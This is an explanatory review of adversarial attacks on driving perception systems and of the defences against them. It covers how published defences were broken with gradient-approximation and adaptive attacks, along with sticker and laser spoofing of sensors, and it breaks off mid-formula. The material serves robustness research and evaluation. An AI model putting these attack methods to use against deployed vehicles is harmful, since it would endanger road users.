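# Do defences against specific adversarial perturbations make perception systems durably robust?

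## What is being attacked, and what would count as lasting robustness?

A perception system turns sensor readings into statements about the world, such as that a stop sign stands 20 metres ahead or that a pedestrian is crossing from the left. Driver-assistance features, robotaxis and delivery robots depend on these systems, most of which now use deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples rather than following hand-written rules. Around 2013, two research groups independently showed how to compute small changes to an input that make a model give a wrong answer, according to the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). A deliberate change of this kind, digital or physical, is called an adversarial perturbation. A person looking at the altered picture may not notice it.

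Researchers have since proposed many defences, and a good number work against the attacks they were designed to stop. It is harder to establish whether they keep working once attackers have studied them. That depends on what the attacker can change and how the rest of the machine responds to a wrong answer.

### One stop sign, from lens to brake

As a car approaches a junction at 30 miles an hour, its camera produces a stream of images. Each image is a grid of numbers giving the brightness of red, green and blue at every pixel. A detector, such as a network from the widely used YOLO family, takes one image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label ("stop sign") and a confidence score. A classifier does the simpler job of giving the whole image one label. Most of the theory of adversarial perturbations developed from work on classifiers.

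Detectors miss objects even when nobody interferes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, used a phone to film an unaltered roadside stop sign from distances of 45 metres down to 4. YOLO v2, an older detector, found the sign in none of the frames from 20 to 25 metres, 31.3% of those from 15 to 20, 71.3% of those from 10 to 15, and all of those closer than 10. A tracker can compensate for some of these misses. It links detections from one frame to the next, predicts where the sign should appear (often with a Kalman filter, a standard way of estimating position and motion from noisy measurements) and keeps the sign on its list through a few missed frames. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that commercial systems commonly hold a sign's type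 and position in memory for much longer, until the car has passed it.

Cars with several sensors combine their data, which is called sensor fusion. LiDAR sends out laser pulses and builds a cloud of points with precise distances, while radar measures range and speed. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) distinguish two fusion designs in *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on driving perception. Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and then matches the results, for example by projecting a LiDAR box into the camera image and accepting the pair if the boxes overlap by more than a set threshold. Early fusion merges the data before detection, so one network processes all of it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a robotaxi design closer to early fusion, in which a single encoder processes camera, LiDAR and radar data over time and outputs objects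 and other features. The camera probably matters most for a stop sign, since LiDAR can locate a flat plate on a pole but reveals much less about what is printed on it.

The planner combines this picture of the scene with a map and predictions of how other road users will move, then picks a trajectory. A controller turns the trajectory into steering and braking. In the 2023 experiment, the car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 miles an hour, so a correct detection that first came at 12 metres would have been too late.

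As Khan and colleagues point out, each stage assumes that the one before it was right, so an error can reach the brakes. But not every attack gets that far. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier review of 53 papers, describes two gaps an attack has to cross. An attacker who can compute the right pixel changes still has to produce them with a sticker or a laser, and a detector error still has to persist through tracking and planning before the car does anything wrong. Because of the second gap, some researchers measure where the car ends up. *AdROD* (2026), which proposes a hardened detector, sorts simulated approaches to an attacked stop sign into safe stops before the line, marginal stops on or slightly beyond it, and missed stops, where the car never brakes for the sign.

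### What the attacker can change

No defence holds against an attacker who can do anything, so every claim of robustness needs a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals (any wrong label, or one particular wrong label), knowledge and capabilities. For images, researchers usually express the capabilities as a perturbation set *S*, the collection of all changes the attacker may make. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, then define the adversarial error rate of a model *f* as

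$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{adv}}(f;S)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{r\in S}\ \ell\big(f(x+r),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an image drawn from the distribution 𝒟 of images the model will be given, *y* is its correct label, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The maximum makes this a worst-case measure, so an image counts as a failure if any change in *S* makes the model misclassify it. The expectation averages over images, giving the share on which an ideal attacker would succeed.

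Nobody can compute the worst-case error directly for a realistic network. Much of this research uses the CIFAR-10 collection, whose colour images are 32 by 32 pixels and so have 3,072 values each. If each value can change by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, an image has roughly 10^3780 permitted variants. Researchers therefore run an attack and count its successes, which gives a lower limit on the error. A reported robust accuracy of 60% means that the strongest attack anyone tried failed on 60% of the images, and a better attack can only lower that figure.

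The most common perturbation sets limit the size of the change by a norm, a rule for measuring how far apart two images are. An L∞ limit caps the largest change to any single value. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) compares it to a budget that every pixel may spend in full, with no cap on how many pixels do so. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. L1, as *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks* (2023) defines it, adds up the absolute changes, so the attacker can spend the allowance on a few strong dots or spread it thinly. Two changes to a 32-by-32 image, with values on a scale from 0 to 1, show how differently the norms rank the same things:

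| Change | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| Turn one black pixel white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |

An L∞ limit of 8/255 allows the faint shift but not the white dot, and an L1 limit of 10 does the opposite. The two changes have nearly the same L2 norm, so most L2 limits would allow both or neither.

None of these norms tracks human perception well. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but, for most images, is a large change in every such norm. They also doubt that real attackers would confine themselves to tiny changes. Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down without knowing anything about machine learning. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match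 real threats poorly but defend their use because a model that fails against such small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones. Together, these positions imply that failure inside a small norm limit is strong evidence of weakness, while success there is only weak evidence of safety on a road.

Physical attacks have different limits. With an adversarial patch, the attacker may change pixels by any amount but only within one region, such as part of a sign's face. The pattern must still work after printing and under changes in distance, angle and light. Other attacks use shaped objects to alter the scene itself. Khan and colleagues' examples include cardboard cut-outs, cargo on a car's roof, and foil-wrapped objects that can mislead camera, LiDAR and radar together. An attacker can also leave the scene alone and feed the sensor a false signal. Laser pulses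 can add phantom points to a LiDAR cloud, radio waves can create or erase a radar target, and sound can blur a camera's image. These attacks have no natural counterpart to the 8/255 limit. Their perturbation sets depend on practical limits, such as how large a sticker can be before someone removes it or how well a laser can track a moving car, and these limits shift as equipment gets cheaper.

### How an attacker finds the change

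In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's inner workings and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. An attacker without access to the model can also rely on transfer, where a perturbation made for one model also works against another.

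Commercial sign recognition systems are closed to outsiders, so a realistic attack on one is a black-box attack. Carlini and colleagues still want defenders to assume a white-box attacker, following the principle, held by cryptographers since the nineteenth century, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a replaceable key becomes public. That seems right for any defence meant to last. A car maker's model, for example, is installed in thousands of vehicles, and an attacker can buy one and take it apart.

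The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent. The gradient of the model's loss *L* gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would make the answer worse. Starting from the image *x*, or from a random point near it, the attacker repeats the step that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the yardstick of the field:

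$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each value, α is the step size, θ is the model's parameters, and Π projects the result back to the nearest point that *S* permits. If a pixel value starts at 100, the limit is 8, the step is 2, and raising the value keeps increasing the loss, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. Each step updates all the values in this way at once.

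Mądry and colleagues ran this procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a model robust to projected gradient descent would resist every other attack that uses gradients. The evidence is good, but it covers only one way of searching within one perturbation set.

### Three ways to respond

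A targeted defence changes the model, or how its input is processed, to counter particular attacks or one perturbation set. One example is a filter that blurs out sticker-like patterns. Another is adversarial training, in which the developer generates perturbations during training and teaches the model to answer correctly despite them. Mądry and colleagues meant their version to avoid the narrowness of other defences by targeting every perturbation in *S* rather than a few known attacks, but someone still has to choose *S* beforehand. The driving literature is narrower still. About three quarters of the studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed either propose no defence or counter one specific attack.

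Redundancy leaves the vulnerable model unchanged and adds a second detector of different design, or a second sensor, to do the same task, so that one can fail without the whole system failing. This helps only to the extent that the two fail independently. A second camera adds very little if it runs the same network on the same stickered sign.

A consistency check compares the output with other evidence. If the detector reports no stop sign, but the map shows one at this junction and the system was tracking it half a second ago, something is wrong, whatever the perturbation looked like. The check does not require a catalogue of attacks, but it does require evidence that the attacker has not also changed, and a safe response when the output and the evidence disagree.

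In a deployed system the responses overlap. Waymo fuses three types of sensor and runs a separate validation layer in the car to verify the trajectories that its generative model proposes. Waymo's account does not make clear how independent that layer is, and it attributes the validation partly to objects and road elements that the same underlying model produces. If a perturbation removed the stop sign from that list, a validator that relied on the list would approve the wrong trajectory.

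### Who moves last

What separates a lasting defence from a temporary one is mostly the order of moves. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender's job is manageable: collect examples of the attack and train on them. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls that case easy. It also notes that white-box evaluation implies the reverse order, with the defender committing to a model and the attacker then choosing against it. Let *J*(θ, *a*) be the expected loss when the defender picks parameters θ and the attacker picks method *a*. For any such function,

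$$\min_\theta\,\max_a\,J(\theta,a)\ \ \ge\ \ \max_a\,\min_\theta\,J(\theta,a)$$

The left-hand side describes an attacker who chooses after seeing the model, and the right-hand side describes a defender who chooses after seeing the attack. Moving second never hurts the defender and usually helps. Testing a defence only on attacks that predate it in effect measures the right-hand side.

The defender commits first, by deploying a model that people can then examine for years. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who broke several published defences, describe the imbalance in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). An attacker has to find only one way through, while a defender must show that none exists. Durable robustness is performance that survives attacks devised after deployment, including kinds the defence was not designed for. A defence can fall short in three ways, each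 of which calls for different evidence.

If someone finds a better attack within the same perturbation set, the defender's claim was false from the start, and the earlier test was too weak to expose it. Checking for this requires adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of how the defence works. Even if those attacks fail, a better one may still exist unless there is a certificate, a proof covering every perturbation in the set.

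An attacker may also use perturbations outside the set. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to L2 changes no larger than 1.5. Defeating it with changes that keep L∞ below 0.1 still makes the car miss the sign, but it does not disprove the claim, since such changes can reach an L2 size of about 5.5 on a 32-by-32 image. Tramèr and Boneh account for this by letting the attacker pick the worst perturbation from any of several sets. If faint noise defeats a model on 10% of images and small rotations defeat it on a different 10%, the average error across the two attacks is 10%, but an attacker free to choose between them succeeds on 20%.

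The deployed system can also change without any new attack. An adversarial error rate is measured on one function *f*, and companies regularly replace *f*. Waymo retrains its driver on flagged incidents and compresses large "teacher" models into smaller "student" models that fit in the car. This procedure, as the company describes it, doesn't guarantee that robustness measured on a teacher carries over to its student, or from one version to the next. An update may also break an attack built for the old parameters. Operating conditions change too, and a test in clear light would not cover an altered stop sign in severe sun glare. In one experiment in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), that combination left the perception system without reliable or consistent detections inside the safety margin.

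## What happens when the attacker knows the defence?

Since 2016, researchers have repeatedly attacked published image-classifier defences with full knowledge of how they worked. Most of these defences lost most or all of their reported robustness. The failures had much in common, and the methods that exposed them are now standard for testing new defences.

### Distillation and ten detectors

An early case, defensive distillation, cut the success rate of an existing attack to 0.45% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The defence works on the last step of a classifier, the softmax, which turns a raw score *z* for each label (a logit) into a probability:

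$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature *T* is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The developer trains one network at a high temperature, such as 100, and trains a second at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The developer then runs the second network at a temperature of 1. At *T* = 100, a network needs logits about 100 times larger than usual to give a confident answer, and its logits stay that large when the temperature drops.

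Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that distillation had increased the average summed size of an image's logits from 5.8 to 482. The old attack chose pixels by their effect on the logits, so it could give weight to a label's score moving from −100 to −90, although the label's probability is practically zero at both values. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the distillation temperature *T* and followed the gradient of the resulting probabilities. With that and two smaller changes, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and altered about 36 pixels in each. It succeeded on 86% against an ordinary network, so distillation had blocked one search method without removing the errors.

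Other designers tried to detect perturbed images and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten such detectors against attackers who did not know about the detector, those who knew its design but not its trained parameters, and those who knew everything. One detector added an extra label, "adversarial", to the classifier. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of the perturbations made by attackers unaware of it. An attacker who knew about the label could treat it as one more answer to avoid. This attack succeeded every time, with perturbations only 10% larger on average.

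Some detectors relied on quirks of the test images. One looked for unusual statistical components in the pixels. It worked on MNIST because the border of a digit image is almost always black, and standard attacks leave faint marks there. An attacker can leave the border unchanged, and on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 the difference between original and perturbed images disappeared. Another detector measured how typical an image's internal features were for its label. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the perturbed images scored as more typical than their originals.

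The hardest detector to beat used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. It classified each image many times with dropout on and raised an alarm if the answers varied. The detector still caught 60% of the images perturbed by the first attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for it, and they would have reported it as fairly good if they had stopped there. They traced the attack's failure to a badly scaled loss and instead searched for a perturbation that fooled many fixed versions of the network at once, which succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times larger than without the defence but were still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner called this the only defence of the ten that was "not completely broken".

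### How a defence can hide the gradient

A toy classifier with a single input shows what usually goes wrong. It outputs "stop sign" below 0.55 and "something else" above. The defence rounds the input to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before the comparison, to try to remove small perturbations. An input of 0.52 becomes 0.5, so the output is "stop sign". Every input near 0.52 also rounds to 0.5, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent never moves. But adding 0.04 gives 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 and crosses the threshold. The output changes at 0.55 with or without the defence, so rounding removes the gradient the attacker would follow but doesn't correct the error.

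Athalye and colleagues named this effect obfuscated gradients and described three causes, each of which an attacker can work around. Rounding and similar operations shatter the gradient, leaving it at zero or pointing the wrong way. Random operations make the gradient change from one run to the next. Defences that pass an image through many rounds of computation can make the gradient vanish or explode.

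For a shattered gradient, the attacker runs the defence normally but substitutes a smooth function when computing the gradient. If a preprocessing step *g* returns something close to its input, the simplest substitute is to pretend that *g* did nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\ \approx\ \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The method, called backward pass differentiable approximation, replaces the slope of zero in the toy example with a slope of 1. With steps of 0.02, the attack moves from 0.52 to 0.54, where nothing changes, and then to 0.56, where the answer flips.

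For a randomised defence, the attacker averages. If *t* is one random draw of the defence's transformation, the gradient of the average output is the average of the gradients, which *n* samples can estimate:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The formula only works if *f* has a usable gradient, but averaging can help even when it doesn't have one. Suppose the toy defence adds a random shift between −0.05 and 0.05 before rounding. An input of 0.52 becomes 0.5 in 80% of runs and 0.6 in the other 20%, for an average of 0.52. An input of 0.56 averages 0.56. The attacker can compare these averages to recover the slope of 1 that rounding had hidden. The random shift also makes the classifier worse, since it now gives the wrong answer for an untouched input of 0.52 one time in five.

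When a defence makes gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can search over a different variable. If the defence replaces each image with a similar one from a restricted family, the attacker searches among images already in that family, which the defence leaves unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six completely and one partially, while staying within the perturbation sets that the designers had chosen. One of the seven, thermometer encoding, resembles the toy example because it turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Another resizes and pads each image at random. Its designers had called an attack that averages over many random choices "computationally impossible",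 but that attack reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

Readers can find signs of obfuscated gradients in a defence's published results by checking whether attacks perform as expected. Attacks with many steps should beat those with one, and attackers who can see the model's parameters should beat those who can't. Random guessing should not find errors that gradient descent misses, and every attack should succeed when the size of the perturbation is unlimited.

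### Thirteen designers who had tried

By 2020 most designers were following this advice and testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and defeated every one. For twelve of them, the designers replied and agreed that the attacks worked. The table gives five results from the two re-evaluations, all with an L∞ limit of about 8/255.

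| Defence | Robust accuracy reported | After re-evaluation | Re-evaluated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| *k*-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
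| Mixup inference, with adversarial training | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |

*k*-winners-take-all deliberately makes the gradient erratic. Each layer keeps its largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image changes which ones are kept and makes the loss jump. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps enough to show the overall slope.

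The error-correcting codes, a defence that combines several networks, hid the gradient by accident. The defence took logarithms of numbers very close to zero, and rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic ruined the gradient. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guess, which gives about 10% accuracy on ten equally common labels. The designers reported nearly 40% at that limit, which was a clue that the gradient was hidden, but they took the decline to that level as evidence of real robustness.

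In other cases the gradient was sound and the attacker's loss was wrong. One detector compared a classifier's logits before and after adding random noise to the image, on the theory that perturbed images are unusually sensitive to noise. Standard attacks do give themselves away like this. Some stop just past the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the answer, while others push on to abnormally high confidence. The designers reported catching 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues took a genuine image *x*ₜ from another class and searched for a perturbed image *x*′ whose logits matched it:

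$$\min_{x'}\ \big\|z(x')-z(x_t)\big\|_2^2$$

The attack searched for images with the logits of an ordinary cat, which are neither suspiciously close to the decision boundary nor classified with suspiciously high confidence. These images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them. When the search also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

Another evaluation used a loss that could rise without bringing the attacker closer to success. The defence had a separate detector for each label, and an attack needed a high score from only one wrong label's detector. The designers' attack tried to raise all the wrong labels' scores at once, which wasted most of the permitted perturbation. Aiming at one label at a time cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in another. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to hold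 because its designers "seemed to have done everything right".

None of these attacks needed a new technique. In several evaluations, the designers had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without fitting it to their own defence, or had stopped the search too soon. For one group of networks trained to disagree with each other, a larger step size alone reduced accuracy under attack from 48% to 26%, and running the search for longer reduced it to 10%. The quality of an adaptive evaluation therefore depends on the effort and ingenuity of the person doing it, and designers have little incentive to break their own defences.

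### AutoAttack and the limits of a fixed test

One way to address uneven effort is to use a standard test that needs no tuning. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced one called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks and counts the defence as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that halve the step size when progress stalls and restart from the best point so far. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries random changes, keeping those that help the attack.

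The two gradient attacks differ in their loss. One uses the standard loss, which inflated logits can flatten to zero. The other uses a ratio of logits, where *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the largest and third largest:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so inflating the logits, as defensive distillation did, no longer protects the model. With one CIFAR-10 defence, the model still classified 89% of images correctly under the attack that used the standard loss, but none under the attack that used the ratio.

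Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that used no randomness. It found lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported in all but one case, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points in 13 cases and 30 points in 8. Among the defences whose claims were about right, the best were nearly all forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues had likewise failed to disprove the claims of the two ICLR 2018 defences that used no obfuscated gradients, both of them based on adversarial training. In Croce and Hein's tests, the CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues had trained this way fell from a reported 47% to 44%, and the strongest model, which had also learned from additional data, fell from 62.5% to 59.5%. An attacker still succeeds against these two models on 40% to 56% of the images.

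Adding another defence to adversarial training often reduced accuracy under attack. Accuracy fell to 30% with thermometer encoding and 0.16% with *k*-winners-take-all, both well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The extra component probably weakened the attack used to generate the training examples, so the model was never trained on strong ones. Mixup inference, which blends each image with others before classifying it, made little difference. The adversarially trained model scored 43.9% with it and 42.5% without it.

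A good score on AutoAttack does not prove robustness. Croce and Hein present it as a minimal test for any new defence. Its four attacks existed before the defence did, so a designer can, deliberately or not, build a defence that stops only those four. Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that, for any proposed attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. AutoAttack left the *k*-winners-take-all defence with 18.5% accuracy, while the attack tailored to that defence left it with 0.16%. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to many detectors, because it does not account for inputs being rejected.

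An attack tailored to a defence is not always the strongest, though. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. The hand-built attack reduced the accuracy of its adversarially trained version to 32%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 26.3%. It is therefore sensible to run both and trust the lower number. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, does roughly this. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that it listed more than 120 models, each with its accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known from any attack.

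### Purification with diffusion models

The same sequence has since played out with a much more sophisticated defence. A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. To use one as a purifier, the defender first adds a moderate amount of noise to the incoming image,

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

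where a smaller α means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise should drown the perturbation, and the model, having learned only from natural images, should rebuild a natural one. No retraining of the classifier is necessary, and the method does not presuppose a particular attack. DiffPure, from 2022, is the best-known version.

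Purification combines all three causes of obfuscated gradients. It is random, it runs for dozens of steps, and computing its exact gradient takes so much memory that early evaluators avoided doing so. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that most designers thought the strongest available attack was to compute the gradient as if the purifier left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this approximation is close for blurring and JPEG compression because they barely alter an image. A diffusion purifier substantially changes even a clean image, so the approximate gradient bears little relation to the real one.

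Better attacks followed quickly. *DiffAttack* (2023) lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20% compared with the best earlier attacks. *ADBM* (2024) still judged the existing tests of DiffPure insufficient and computed the full gradient by recalculating intermediate steps instead of storing them. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024; last revised February 2026) found errors in every earlier implementation of the exact gradient that it examined. In one, rounding caused the forward and backward calculations to use slightly different time steps. Others averaged over too few random runs, or left out part of the gradient for purifiers that use the original image as a guide.

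Most studies also overstated robustness by purifying each attacked image only once before checking the label. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that an attacker can submit the same image again and get a new random draw. If a perturbation succeeds in 20% of purifications, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A car's camera would resubmit a stickered sign with every frame, although a tracker can tolerate an occasional error. Kassis and colleagues measured robust accuracy below 17.19% when they used corrected gradients and several purifications per image.

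They also tested a fairer version of the defence, in which the classifier labels many purified copies of each input and takes the majority label. This version kept some robustness against the usual norm-limited perturbations, but smooth, low-frequency changes that shift neighbouring pixels together cut its robust accuracy to about 0%. The two results come from different perturbation sets, but the second matters because much of the purifier's appeal was the hope that it would work against any kind of attack.

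Researchers disagree about how best to attack these systems. *DiffHammer* argues that averaging the gradient over all random draws can mislead the search, so it concentrates on the vulnerable draws. Kassis and colleagues found that plain averaging works better once the gradients are correct, and that attacks adapted to diffusion, including *DiffHammer*'s, interfere with it. Researchers agree more on why purification falls short. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes most of the apparent robustness to randomness, which keeps the attacker from finding an effective direction, and finds that purification has little ability to remove a perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities* similarly finds that purifiers seldom restore the clean image and instead tend to smooth perturbations into some consistent response. Kassis and colleagues also argue on theoretical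 grounds that an attack with accurate gradients steers the diffusion model itself, since it too is a neural network.

The newest purifiers adjust the image by optimisation rather than running the denoising steps once. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, combine the model's estimates at several noise levels and report higher robust accuracy than earlier purifiers under adaptive L∞ attacks, though L2 perturbations were harder to defend against. They attacked the whole system, including the optimisation loop, and warn that an attack that differentiates the loop incorrectly can make such a defence look far stronger than it is. This is a better evaluation than DiffPure first received. But the designers again ran the attacks themselves, and the thirteen defences broken in 2020 are a reason to wait for independent tests.

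### Does the attacker really know that much?

Carlini and Wagner used their third kind of attacker to test the objection that these experiments are unrealistic because nobody outside a car company has its model's parameters. They split the MNIST training data in half, trained the defended classifier on one half and gave the attacker only the other. The attacker trained a substitute with the same defence, computed perturbations for it, and tried them on the real model.

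98% of these perturbations worked against the detector with the extra "adversarial" label. Their average L2 size was 5.3, compared with 2.26 for an attacker who had the parameters. But the same transfer attack needed 5.1 on a classifier with no defence, so the defence made the perturbations only about 4% larger, and nearly all of the added difficulty came from hiding the parameters.

This evidence is limited to an attacker who knew the design, had data of the same kind, and faced no fixed cap on the size of the perturbation. An attacker with only a rough idea of the model would probably do worse than Carlini and Wagner's. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, because two networks trained in the same way can still differ greatly internally. But an attacker who can query the real model can match gradient attacks using only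 its final labels, if the attack runs for long enough.

Athalye and colleagues think a defence should rely only on secrets the defender can plausibly keep, which may include the model's parameters and the particular random draws. They would always grant the attacker the architecture, the training method and the ability to submit queries. They also reject limits on the attacker's computing time, since making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Designing attacks by hand has been a greater obstacle than computing time. In 2020, before AI agents could write attack code, Tramèr and colleagues thought no tool could automate that work.

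## Does training against one attack protect against others?

Adversarial training kept more of its claimed robustness than the other defences that researchers re-tested. But developers claimed robustness only against the set of perturbations they had trained on, and attackers can use others.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over the training images. Adversarial training puts an attack inside that average:

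$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here δ is a perturbation from the set *S*, and *L* is a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The developer alternates between the two halves of the formula. For each batch of images, projected gradient descent searches *S* for perturbations that raise the loss as far as possible. A training step then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and the attack on the next batch targets the adjusted model. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a common recipe for CIFAR-10, with ten attack steps of 2/255 inside an L∞ limit of 8/255. The attack makes each training step take about nine times as much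 computation as a normal one.

Many developers use a variant called TRADES, which trains on the clean image *x* and its perturbed version *x*′ together:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The second, weighted by β, measures how much the perturbation changes the model's predicted probabilities.

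In the min-max formula, the attacker responds to the model, as real attackers do after deployment. Many of the broken defences only made the model's errors harder to find. Adversarial training changes which inputs the model gets wrong, and it needs usable gradients to do so. This probably explains why its results have held up better, although they don't guarantee how the model will perform in the worst case.

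### What the best models score

In April 2026, the best model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard classified 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under attack, with an L∞ limit of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it in 2024 with 300 million synthetic images. The best accuracy under attack had risen from 44% in 2018, with a model by Mądry and colleagues, to 65.9% in 2020 and 71.1% in 2023. The leaderboard listed no models from after 2024, so it may be missing later progress.

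Scores are much lower on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 labels instead of 10. The top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard correctly classifies 75.22% of clean images and 42.66% of attacked ones.

Several entries add a component to an adversarially trained model. MeanSparse, for example, suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. Another entry adds a neural ODE, a block that processes features by solving a differential equation. The table shows robust accuracy with and without these components.

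| Component and base model | Base model alone | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, top CIFAR-10 model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, a 2023 CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, top CIFAR-100 model | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE, a 2021 CIFAR-10 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases the component appeared to help under AutoAttack, but a better attack lowered the score below the base model's. For MeanSparse, the better attack replaced the new component with a smooth function when computing gradients. For the neural ODE, adding perturbations that transferred from the base model was enough. The robustness of these systems seems to come from adversarial training alone.

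### The remaining error

The best CIFAR-10 model still fails on about 26% of attacked images. To find out whether more computing power would fix this, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss. If the synthetic images were as good as real ones, it would be

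$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

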